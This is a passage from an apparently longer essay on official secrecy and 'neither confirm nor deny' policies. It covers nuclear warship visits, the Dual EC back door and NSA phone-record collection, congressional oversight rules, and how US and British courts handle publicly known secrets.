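Denmark's ban also covered ports, where the ambiguity led to an early election. In April 1988, after retired American naval officers had said that ships routinely carried nuclear weapons on foreign visits, the opposition passed a resolution requiring the government to tell visiting warships about the ban, though not to ask captains what they were carrying. In a statement issued at the Danish government's request, Washington nevertheless warned of "extremely serious consequences" if Denmark applied the ban in a way that conflicted with NCND. Prime Minister Poul Schlüter then called the election, which settled very little.

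Under the compromise that followed, each clearance letter would state that Denmark assumed the ship would comply with Danish rules, without using the word "nuclear". A separate diplomatic note restated the ban and added that the procedure respected NCND. In their reply, the Americans welcomed the assurance about NCND but did not mention the ban. A month later a nuclear-capable destroyer, the USS Conyngham, docked in Aalborg. Danish ministers had reminded the Americans of the rule but, unlike New Zealand's ministers, had not committed to deciding whether a ship complied with it.

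### The weapons leave the ships

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines, and the Navy had removed them by 1992. In 1994 the Clinton administration decided to remove surface ships' ability to carry them. Kristensen thinks the trouble in allied ports helped persuade officials that the weapons weren't worth keeping at sea. That is plausible, but Bush announced the withdrawal as part of a wider package of cuts at the end of the Cold War, and he might have ordered it anyway.

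The NCND policy survived. A 2006 Navy instruction forbade sailors to reveal whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, but the same public document said that the Navy's general policy was not to put them on surface ships or attack submarines. Kristensen's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006) mocks this, with some reason, since the Navy had already made public what it ordered sailors to keep secret.

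The United States did not ease its restrictions on visits by New Zealand's navy until 2012, and did not send a ship to New Zealand until 2016. On 18 October 2016 Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by the destroyer USS Sampson, the first by an American warship since 1983. Key (2016) wrote in *US Navy ship cleared to visit New Zealand* that the law required him to be satisfied that the ship was not nuclear-armed, and that he had approved the visit after considering official advice.

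A New Zealand Herald editorial noted Key's careful wording. He said officials had advised him that the Sampson was not nuclear-powered, but he never said that it was not nuclear-armed. Readers had to infer that from his approval of the visit. The editorial also pointed out that New Zealand had never asked Washington to accept more than a statement like this one. New Zealand's law and the US policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons were both unchanged. The United States had decided that it could tolerate an ally's conclusion about ships that no longer carried such weapons.

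The public had to take Key's conclusion largely on trust. When Lance O'Riley, a citizen, asked for the information behind it, the prime minister refused, as the correspondence in O'Riley's *USS Sampson and the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone* shows. The later release of the Vendémiaire papers shows that the government can publish much of such an assessment, at least for a French patrol frigate.

### A new missile

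The calm depends on American ships not carrying nuclear weapons. The United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines. New America's *Future Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* describes this as an attempt to restore the kind of sea-based option the country gave up after the Cold War. Larsen and Wirtz, writing for the Naval War College in November 2025, ask whether the Navy should change its public statements to reflect the new missile.

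The Department of Defense's *Nuclear-Radiological Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (2015) told officials to say that the United States generally did not deploy nuclear weapons aboard surface ships, attack submarines or aircraft, and then to decline to discuss any particular one. The 2023 version omits the general statement but still has officials decline to discuss particular cases. This leaves host governments with one less piece of evidence to cite, though it doesn't show that deployments have resumed. In November 2024, New Zealand's officials were still advising that the United States no longer deployed nuclear weapons on surface vessels or naval aircraft.

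The new missile is unlikely to enter New Zealand's harbours, because American attack submarines are nuclear-powered and New Zealand law bans them whatever they carry. That ban has come under some pressure. In May 2026 the defence minister, Chris Penk, suggested a public conversation about how nuclear propulsion differs from nuclear weapons. Within days, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon ruled out any change, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Non-negotiable* (2026). In July a new American ambassador said he would like to work on the nuclear policy, though changing the law was not up to him (Otago Daily Times' *US ambassador targets nuclear-free policy* (2026)).

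In August 2026 Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that her government "firmly maintains as a policy direction" the three non-nuclear principles, but she would not comment on a possible review (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*). By early October the government was discussing an exception that would let nuclear-armed ships into Japanese ports in an emergency, according to a Sankei newspaper report relayed by Moskovsky Komsomolets. Officials still had to settle what would count as an emergency and how to reach agreement with local authorities on such visits. The security documents that may contain the exception are due by the end of the year, and the government intends to keep the three principles in them, according to UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*.

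The exception would be more honest than the old arrangement, because voters would know about it. It is based on an answer given to parliament in 2010 by Katsuya Okada, the foreign minister who had released the panel's findings. He said that in such an emergency the government of the day would have to take responsibility for the decision and explain it to the people (Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari*). But a prime minister who explains why she let a nuclear-armed submarine into port also confirms that it was nuclear-armed. Unless Washington waives NCND in that case, she will have to break either that policy or Okada's promise.

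## Surveillance capabilities denied before they were exposed

People near a naval port can see a warship arrive, even if officials won't say what it carries, but electronic surveillance gives outsiders much less to observe. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of classified documents about how the agency intercepts communications. Two of the activities they described had already aroused suspicion. The first involved a standard method of generating random numbers. Independent researchers had spotted a flaw in its published design but couldn't prove that the NSA had planted it. The second was a database of Americans' phone calls, which some members of Congress had known about for years but weren't free to reveal.

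### The Dual EC back door

Encryption software protects messages with secret keys made from random numbers. Computers can gather only a little true randomness, so they use a formula to generate more numbers from it. The formula uses a secret number, its *state*, which is updated at every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the numbers that follow and any keys made from them.

Dual EC (Dual_EC_DRBG) is one such formula. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for US civilian agencies, approved it in 2006 as one of four options. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. This is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the number from the result.

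If the current state is *s*, the next state is the x-coordinate of *s*P. The output is the x-coordinate of *s*Q without its first 16 bits. Eavesdroppers see some of these outputs, because computers send random numbers openly when they set up a secure connection. That is harmless unless somebody knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain what such a person could do:

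1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the true x-coordinate of *s*Q, and the curve's equation then gives the point.
2. Multiply each candidate point by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.
3. Read off the x-coordinate of *s*P, which is the next state.
4. Check which candidate correctly predicts the following output, and discard the rest.

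The same trick works with small whole numbers if one takes powers instead of multiplying points and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let Q be 5 and *d* be 3. P is then 5³, or 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. Somebody who sees only the output, 17, but knows *d* can calculate the next state, because 17³ also leaves 14. Anyone could find *d* by trial and error here, but Dual EC's numbers are at least 256 bits long, which is too long for that method.

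### What outsiders could show

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described the attack in a short conference talk in August 2007. NIST had not explained where Q came from. A suitable *d* exists for any such pair of points, so the risk depended on whether anybody knew it. Shumow and Ferguson couldn't calculate *d* for the official points, so they made their own Q from a number they had chosen. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson state that they are not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they don't know whether the designer had *d*.

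Mathematical analysis could not show whether the designers knew *d*, because a Q made from a secret number looks like any other point. Someone who has *d* can prove it by publishing it, but nobody can prove that they never had it. The designers could have removed most of the doubt by using a public method to derive Q from a public starting value, which would have made it very hard for them to know *d*.

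In 2004, John Kelsey of NIST emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, which implies that someone could once have known *d*. He added that the NSA had vetoed a safer method and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The NSA later told the committee it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". When the emails came out in 2014, Kelsey wrote that he hadn't seen at the time why the answer mattered.

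NIST let users generate their own points but advised against it and refused to certify products that used them. In 2006 other researchers showed that Dual EC's output was noticeably biased. Discarding more of each output would have reduced the bias and closed the back door, but NIST did not change the formula. After the 2007 talk, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told readers not to use Dual EC "under any circumstances".

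More than 50 certified products came to include Dual EC, even though most cryptographers had thought it was finished. RSA, a leading security company, had made it the default in its BSAFE toolkit.

### The 2013 disclosures and RSA's denial

On 5 September 2013 three news organisations published an account of the NSA's campaign against encryption. *Revealed*, by Ball, Borger and colleagues, reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered a weakness in an encryption standard. According to one memo, the NSA eventually became the standard's sole editor. The agency privately called its push for international acceptance "a challenge in finesse". A British document warned that revealing even the "fact of" decryption could destroy the capability at once, so the two governments saw it as what Green and Long would call a clandestine capability.

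The US intelligence director's office replied that everyone knew the NSA broke codes, but complained that the stories had revealed "specific and classified details". The reply came close to acknowledging the reporting as a whole but didn't mention Dual EC.

In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE. In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) attributed this to two people familiar with the contract and noted that the sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue the previous year. The NSA declined to comment. RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator.

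Princeton's CITP blog called RSA's statement an artfully worded quasi-denial. RSA denied that it had known of the flaw or meant to weaken its products, but it didn't deny taking the money or explain why Dual EC remained the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. The denial may still be true, since several of Menn's sources thought government officials had misled the company.

Writers now commonly treat the back door as a fact. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) states that the Snowden revelations confirmed it. The evidence justifies that conclusion, but it isn't an official acknowledgment, and nobody has published *d*. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014, saying the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. But if Menn's sources are right,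 the NSA then paid a company to give Dual EC to thousands of other people.

George also challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life. Bernstein and other researchers had posted such a demonstration the month before. They replaced the points in commercial software with ones whose *d* they knew. A cluster of 16 processors then broke a connection made with one version of RSA's toolkit in under three seconds, and one made with another version in about an hour.

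### How NIST dropped it without a confirmation

NIST advised against Dual EC within days of the September stories, removed it from a draft standard in April 2014 and finished the revision in 2015. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and it never had to establish whether the NSA held *d*.

Outside experts then reviewed what had gone wrong, and their reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. One of the experts, the computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door in Dual EC, but he considered approving the algorithm a mistake even if it hadn't. NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that *could* have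 one.

New Zealand's officials similarly consider what a visiting frigate can carry. A regulator can often answer that kind of question from public information. It was also easy to be strict in this case because NIST had three other generators to recommend. A rule against anything that might hide a back door would be much harder to apply to a product with no substitute.

NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, said in September 2013 that his agency was not "deliberately, knowingly" working to weaken encryption, according to Truthout's *Government Standards Agency Strongly Suggests Dropping Its Own Encryption Standard*. He was probably telling the truth. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it approved Dual EC, and it deferred to the NSA, which had many. A committee urged NIST to hire more experts so it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

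The secrecy also hid a danger to American users. Juniper Networks built Dual EC into its routers with its own Q, which intruders secretly replaced in 2012. They didn't need the NSA's *d* because they could install a point whose *d* they knew. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) cites a Bloomberg report that linked the intruders to the Chinese government. Juniper announced the tampering in December 2015.

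### Phone records and the people who knew

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government secretly began collecting records of domestic phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. USA Today reported the programme in May 2006. The newspaper later said it couldn't confirm that two of the companies it had named had contracts with the National Security Agency, and the government did not confirm the report.

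Later that May the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests in secret, approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials argued that every American's calls were relevant, since they couldn't know in advance which ones would matter. Analysts were supposed to start each search from a number they had reason to suspect, and could then follow its contacts for up to three steps. If everyone has 100 contacts and none overlap, three steps reach about a million people.

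The secret court did restrict the NSA in 2009, after a judge learned that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on one of the agency's alert lists had met the required standard of suspicion. For several months he made the agency get permission for individual searches. But he had learned of the violations from the government, and nobody outside the government could check whether there were others.

The intelligence committees of both houses knew about the programme, but many other legislators did not. Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) recounts that Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican who had helped write the Patriot Act, said after the leak that he and most other members had not been briefed. The administration had prepared a classified description for members to read before they voted on renewing the law, but in 2011 only the Senate committee shared it beyond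 its own members.

### Wyden's question

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had been hinting for years that the government was interpreting the Patriot Act in a way that would shock people. He privately asked the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, about the scale of the agency's collection and didn't get a satisfactory answer. He then told the office of James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, that he would ask in public the next day.

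On 12 March 2013 Wyden asked Clapper whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper said, "No, sir." Wyden asked again, and Clapper said, "Not wittingly", adding that the agency might collect some inadvertently (MPR News' *Senate critic says intelligence chief contradicted himself* (2013)).

Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so without revealing classified information. His staff privately gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but it stood uncorrected until the leak in June. Clapper then told a television interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" reply he could. He later wrote to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" because he had been thinking of a different programme. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first suggests that he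 understood the question.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that Clapper can't have meant to deceive the committee, because its members already knew the truth. That is a fair point about the senators, but the hearing was open, and the public had no way of knowing that the answer was false. The article partly blames the committee for letting the answer stand. The committee could have announced, without revealing any secrets, that the hearing record contained errors and that nobody should rely on it.

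Attentive listeners could have inferred from such an announcement which answer to doubt. Refusing to answer would have had the same problem, because Clapper did not routinely refuse all such questions in public. Officials were more careful after the leak. When Wyden asked Alexander that September about collecting the locations of mobile phones, Alexander read a prepared reply and referred him to a classified supplement (transcript from Senator Wyden's office, 2013).

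### From the leak to the statute

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records. Clapper acknowledged the programme the next day, and officials then had to defend it in public. They credited it with helping to stop dozens of plots, but in July the NSA's deputy director conceded that it had been key to stopping only one (Democracy Now!'s *NSA Confirms Dragnet Phone Records Collection* (2013)).

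Wyden and 25 other senators asked Clapper what the bulk records had achieved that nothing else could, and he cited two cases. In *Wyden and Udall Intelligence Community’s Response Leaves Important Surveillance Questions Unanswered*, Wyden and Senator Mark Udall object that the government could have got the information in both with a court order or an emergency authorisation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members had access to classified material, reviewed the evidence and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

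The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, because the word "relevant" could not cover everyone's calls. The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The judges said Congress could hardly have approved a programme that the public and many of its own members knew nothing about. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

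The USA Freedom Act became law on 2 June 2015 and ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. From then on, phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to get those connected to a particular number or similar search term.

Wyden had failed to stop the programme from inside the committee, and the leak alone hadn't changed most of his colleagues' minds. In October 2013 the committee voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept it. The full House had come much closer to ending it that July, when an amendment to cut off its funding failed by 205 to 217. Members who had known about the programme longest were generally more comfortable with it than those who had just found out. They may have understood its value better, or grown used to hearing only the agency's side. The board's findings make the second explanation more plausible.

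### Who gets told

Since the Manhattan Project, when officials chose for themselves which few legislators to tell, Congress has written rules about whom the executive must inform.

| Type of activity | Who must normally hear of it | Who hears in restricted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Both intelligence committees | In practice, sometimes only their leaders |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, before it begins | Eight congressional leaders |
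| Defence special access programme | The defence committees, 30 days before it begins | The chair and senior minority member of each |

US law defines *covert action* as activity meant to influence conditions abroad where the government intends its role not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". The president must approve each action in a written finding and can't authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a statute. In extraordinary circumstances he may limit notice to the party leaders in each house and the top two members of each intelligence committee (the "Gang of Eight"). The committees can't veto an operation.

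Covert action law excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, even if the government refuses to acknowledge them, so it wouldn't have applied to the collection of phone records or, presumably, to Dual EC. It fits sabotage such as Stuxnet better, if the United States took part, although it also excludes traditional military activities.

*Special access programmes* are classified programmes with tighter limits on access than their level of secrecy would normally require. The Pentagon acknowledges that some of them exist and keeps only the details secret. It calls a programme "unacknowledged" if its existence is also classified, whether the programme is totally secret or widely suspected, as the F-117 was before its unveiling.

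The most restricted programmes are *waived*. The defence secretary can leave information about them out of the usual reports to Congress if including it would harm national security. He must instead give that information, with his reasons, to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, a dozen people at most. Other members may therefore vote on a budget that funds a programme they don't know about.

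### When an overseer disagrees

In July 2003, the White House briefed Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and a few others on the NSA's post-2001 surveillance, which included the collection of phone records. He couldn't consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and put a copy in a safe. The letter later proved that he had objected, but it didn't change the programme.

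A dissenter on a full committee has more options. He can question officials in private, write classified letters, vote against the agency's budget or delay a bill. Cutting off money is the strongest option, but it takes a majority, and a member who can't describe a programme to colleagues will struggle to win one.

He can also try to make the facts public. The 1976 resolution that set up the Senate committee allows it to vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. Wyden had little hope of winning such a vote, given how his colleagues voted even after the leak.

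A senator can also disclose classified information on the Senate floor. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But the Senate can punish its members or even expel them, and the executive branch might tell the committee less in future. Wyden chose to hint and ask questions, which kept his access but left the public to guess what he meant.

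### The case for keeping the circle small

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of a leak that year is about 8 per cent when eight legislators know and more than 99 per cent when all 535 do. Legislators also have reasons to talk that officials lack, such as elections and daily calls from reporters. An agency that trusts its overseers to keep quiet may tell them more.

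The argument for secrecy is strongest for a clandestine capability such as the Dual EC back door, since a user who learned of it could switch to another generator in an afternoon. A full debate in Congress would therefore have ended the operation. The NSA's 2013 budget request described its wider effort to influence encryption standards, but it isn't publicly known whether the agency told any legislator about this algorithm.

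But even when only eight legislators know a secret, thousands of officials and contractors may already know it, so telling another thirty legislators doesn't increase the risk of a leak much. Snowden was a contractor. A small circle can also leave out the people most likely to notice a problem. An independent cryptographer could have warned the NSA that somebody might replace Q, as the intruders at Juniper did.

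The case for secrecy was weaker for the phone records from the start. The NSA continued to collect them for more than two years after the leak, so the programme could evidently operate in public. Some targets may have changed their habits, but officials had mainly protected a reading of the law that might not survive public debate. To address secret readings of the law, the USA Freedom Act requires the government to publish the surveillance court's significant legal opinions, or at least summaries of them, and lets the court appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government.

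## How courts treat official secrets that are publicly known

In the United States, people who suspect a secret programme can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue the agency if it refuses. Judges may then have to rule on a programme that newspapers have described for years but the government won't admit to. American judges mostly ask whether the government has already acknowledged the fact in dispute. British judges have often avoided confirming or denying such secrets by ruling on hypothetical facts, but in November 2026 a British tribunal confirmed one against the government's wishes.

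### The ship behind the Glomar response

In 1974 the CIA used the ship Hughes Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes owned the ship and was using it to mine the seabed. When reporters learned the truth, the CIA's director, William Colby, asked editors to hold the story, and most of them did until March 1975. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, then requested the agency's records of those approaches to the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

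The CIA's argument had some merit, because admitting that it had asked editors to keep quiet about the ship would have confirmed its involvement with the ship. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that an agency might sometimes have to refuse to say whether records exist. But the court required the CIA to first explain the refusal publicly, in as much detail as it could. The judges could look at secret evidence without Phillippi's lawyers only after she had a chance to challenge that explanation. The government later dropped the refusal, admitted the CIA's role and released some of the records.

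Agencies have given Glomar responses ever since, although the Act never mentions them. Judges allow one only when saying whether records exist would cause a harm that the Act's exemptions cover, such as revealing classified information. This isn't hard to show, because judges give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement about classified matters and accept its reasons if they seem logical or plausible, as the same appeals court explained in 2013 in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*.

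### What counts as official acknowledgment

A requester who can't fault the agency's reasons has another way to win, which is to show that the government has already given the secret away. The appeals court set out the test in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), after a historian requested records about a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo who had vanished in New York in 1956. The test has three parts:

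1. The information requested must be as specific as the information already released.
2. It must match the information already released.
3. The earlier release must have been an official and documented disclosure.

Suppose an agency's director says in a speech that the agency has worked with foreign telephone companies since 2015. A requester who asks whether it works with one particular company fails the first part of the test, because the speech named none. A requester who asks about the 1990s fails the second part. A third requester has the company's name and the right dates but fails the last part, because they came from a leaked memo or a retired spy's memoirs.

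The test is somewhat easier to pass against a Glomar response, because the agency is hiding only whether it has any records on the subject. The requester needs an official statement showing that the records exist, and can address their contents later.

Press reports don't count as official acknowledgment, however many there are. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it, and newspapers reported that it had turned to the NSA for help. The privacy group EPIC requested the correspondence, and the NSA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that any existed. In *EPIC v. NSA* (2012), EPIC argued that some of the records, such as unsolicited messages from Google, would reveal nothing about the agency's work. The judges disagreed, reasoning that even the existence of such messages might reveal whether the NSA had looked into the attack, and that companies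 might hesitate to contact the agency if it had to disclose that they had done so. The newspaper stories didn't change the result because nobody at the NSA had confirmed them.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had better evidence in the 2013 case. It had asked the CIA for records on the use of drones to kill particular people, and the agency had refused to say whether it had any. A CIA official swore that an answer would show whether the agency was involved in drone strikes, or at least had an "intelligence interest" in them. But President Barack Obama had talked about the strikes on a live internet forum. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had said in a speech that the government carried them out and used all its intelligence capabilities to decide when to do so. Leon Panetta, as CIA director, had told an audience that the strikes were very precise and "the only game in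 town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership.

None of these men had said that the CIA had documents about drones. The judges thought this made no difference, because Panetta could hardly have vouched for the precision of the strikes without reading anything about them. They found the CIA's position "neither logical nor plausible" and declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". The agency had already partly abandoned that position shortly after filing its brief, when it told a court in New York that it had some records on targeted killing.

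The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. The ACLU had asked for records about drones flown by anyone, including the armed forces, so the CIA could admit to having records without admitting that it flew drones. A request limited to the CIA's own drones would have been much harder to win, because the judges thought no official had acknowledged that the agency had any.

In *Connell v. CIA* (2024), James Connell, a lawyer for a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, requested records about the CIA's control of a camp there. A declassified Senate report had stated that prisoners who arrived in 2006 remained under the CIA's "operational control". The agency released some material and gave a Glomar response for any records that would reveal a connection it had not acknowledged. The appeals court upheld that response because a Senate committee, unlike a president or the CIA's director, doesn't speak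 for the agency, and the other documents Connell relied on didn't establish that further records existed.

This rule makes outcomes fairly predictable, but it also gives officials a bad incentive to leak information anonymously rather than disclose it openly. Brennan said in his speech that Obama had told officials to be more open about drones. The CIA lost its Glomar response because of that openness. If an unnamed official had given a reporter the same facts, the government would have made them public and could still have refused to answer the ACLU.

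### A prison that everyone could locate

The Supreme Court dealt with a widely known secret in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). The case was about the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. After Abu Zubaydah was captured in Pakistan in 2002, the CIA held him at secret sites, where interrogators waterboarded him dozens of times. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that one of the sites was in Poland. Polish prosecutors were investigating, and Zubaydah wanted to help them by getting testimony from James Mitchell and John Jessen, psychologists who had worked on the interrogations as CIA contractors.

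The government was willing to let a good deal about the interrogations come out, much of it already public, but it objected to anything that would confirm or deny that a site had been in Poland. A lower court thought it made little sense to call this a secret, given the European ruling and the remarks of a former Polish president. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that information can be in the public domain and still be a state secret. He reasoned that foreign intelligence services work with the CIA because they trust it not to expose them. If Mitchell and Jessen confirmed the location, it would amount to the CIA confirming it, and other services would see that the agency had broken its word.

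The best argument for refusing to confirm a known fact is that foreign intelligence services want to know the CIA will stay silent about their help, even after journalists have uncovered it. This argument holds even if a foreign spy chief already knows where a CIA prison was.

Justice Elena Kagan accepted the argument but would have let the case continue. She thought the contractors could testify about how the CIA had treated Zubaydah without saying where it had happened. The majority dismissed the case because Zubaydah wanted the testimony for a Polish investigation, so almost any answer would have pointed to Poland. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented in full. He began with Justice Felix Frankfurter's line that there comes a point where judges should not be ignorant of what they know as ordinary people. The appeals court had used the same line in the drone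 case. Gorsuch suspected that the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Gorsuch had a point that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment, since it had already admitted most of what was shameful except where it happened. But a government with that motive may also have promised an ally secrecy. The weakness in Breyer's opinion is that almost any joint operation involves such a promise, so a court that accepts it once as a reason for secrecy will find it hard to reject later.

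### What a successful requester gets

When a Glomar response fails, the agency has to admit that it has records, but it doesn't have to release them. The appeals court sent the drone case back to the trial judge, where the CIA could still argue that each record was exempt from release. Agencies normally make this argument in a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withheld document and gives the legal reason for withholding it.

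Requesters may learn little even from the list, because judges may let an agency describe documents by broad category or submit the list for the judge alone to read. In the New York case, the CIA proposed what it called a "no number, no list" response. It would admit having records but wouldn't say how many there were, what kind they were or when they were written, so the requesters would have learned almost nothing new.

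The ACLU's victory yielded few documents. The CIA eventually said that it had some legal memoranda and thousands of classified intelligence reports about drone strikes, but in 2015 a judge let it withhold them. Requesters in the New York litigation obtained more. In 2014 the appeals court there released much of a government memorandum on the legality of killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who had died in a drone strike in Yemen. Officials had by then publicly explained most of the memorandum's reasoning.

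An agency's admission that records exist still has some value. Once requesters know about the records, they can argue about them and ask Congress why nobody may see them. Until the agency admits the records exist, it can end the lawsuit without telling a judge in public whether there are any.

### Assumed facts

Americans who win such a case may learn that records exist without ever learning whether the activity was legal. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public authorities, can rule publicly on whether an activity is legal while the government still refuses to say whether it takes place. To do this, the judges work from *assumed facts*, which they treat as true for the sake of argument. In *The Ticker Tape*, Keenan and Basri (2026) describe how the tribunal used this method after Edward Snowden leaked documents from the NSA and GCHQ, Britain's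 electronic intelligence agency.

1. Somebody complains of surveillance, usually on the strength of a leak or a newspaper report. The government neither confirms nor denies it.
2. The parties agree on a set of facts to suppose. They might suppose, for example, that GCHQ breaks into phones under a single warrant that covers everyone in a certain group.
3. Lawyers for both sides argue in public about whether the law would allow this.
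4. The tribunal publishes a ruling. It is conditional: if GCHQ does this, it is (or isn't) acting lawfully.
5. The judges then apply the ruling to what really happened. They do this in a closed hearing, without the public or the people who complained.

The last step usually doesn't give a clear answer either. A complainant who loses learns only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour, which could mean that nobody spied on them or that somebody did so legally. Complainants who win do find out that they were spied on. In 2015 the tribunal revealed that GCHQ had broken its own rules in handling the communications of two human rights groups, including Amnesty International.

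In 2014 the campaign group Privacy International and seven internet companies brought a case alleging that GCHQ was hacking computers and phones, as leaked documents suggested. GCHQ would neither confirm nor deny it. In February 2015, while the case was under way, the government published a draft code of practice for "equipment interference", its term for hacking, and so acknowledged that its agencies did it. GCHQ later disclosed that about a fifth of its intelligence reports in 2013 had drawn on material obtained by hacking.

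The tribunal still needed assumed facts, because the government had acknowledged hacking in general but no particular operation. In February 2016 it ruled that the system was lawful and that one warrant could cover a whole class of property without naming each device or its owner. Privacy International challenged the second point in the ordinary courts, and in 2021 the High Court ruled that the law in question did not allow such general warrants. The complainants therefore won a limit on GCHQ's powers without anyone proving that GCHQ had hacked any phone.

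Keenan and Basri call a deliberate official admission "avowal", and note that several came out of the Snowden cases. These admissions led to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which put many of the powers into one statute. The government chose when to make each admission, and it could settle or withdraw from a case that was going badly to avoid confirming anything. The tribunal removed that choice in the dispute over Apple.

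### The Apple notice becomes public

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British Home Secretary had served Apple with a *technical capability notice* the month before. Such a notice obliges a company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, which can include being able to remove encryption that the company has applied, but it doesn't itself authorise surveillance. The reported notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts files in iCloud storage so that even Apple can't read them. According to the Post, the notice covered users worldwide.

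Neither the Home Office nor Apple could be expected to confirm the reported notice, because the Home Office had a policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND) and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 forbids a company to disclose a notice without permission. But The Times wrote that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the story. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users in February 2025 and brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

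The Home Office first asked the tribunal to hide the existence of the claim and to leave the hearing out of the published list of cases. The judges refused to hold a hearing without the public's knowledge, which would have been "a truly extraordinary step" (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). They published the date, the case number and their own names, but not Apple's name. They also excluded the press, because arguing in public about whether to name Apple would have revealed its identity.

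On 7 April 2025 the judges, Singh and Johnson, ruled that the "bare details" of the case could be made public, meaning who was suing whom and over what kind of power. They said they had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger of disclosure unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed, but they did not accept it. Their reasons are in a private judgment that only the parties have. They added that nobody should take their ruling as indicating whether the press reports were accurate.

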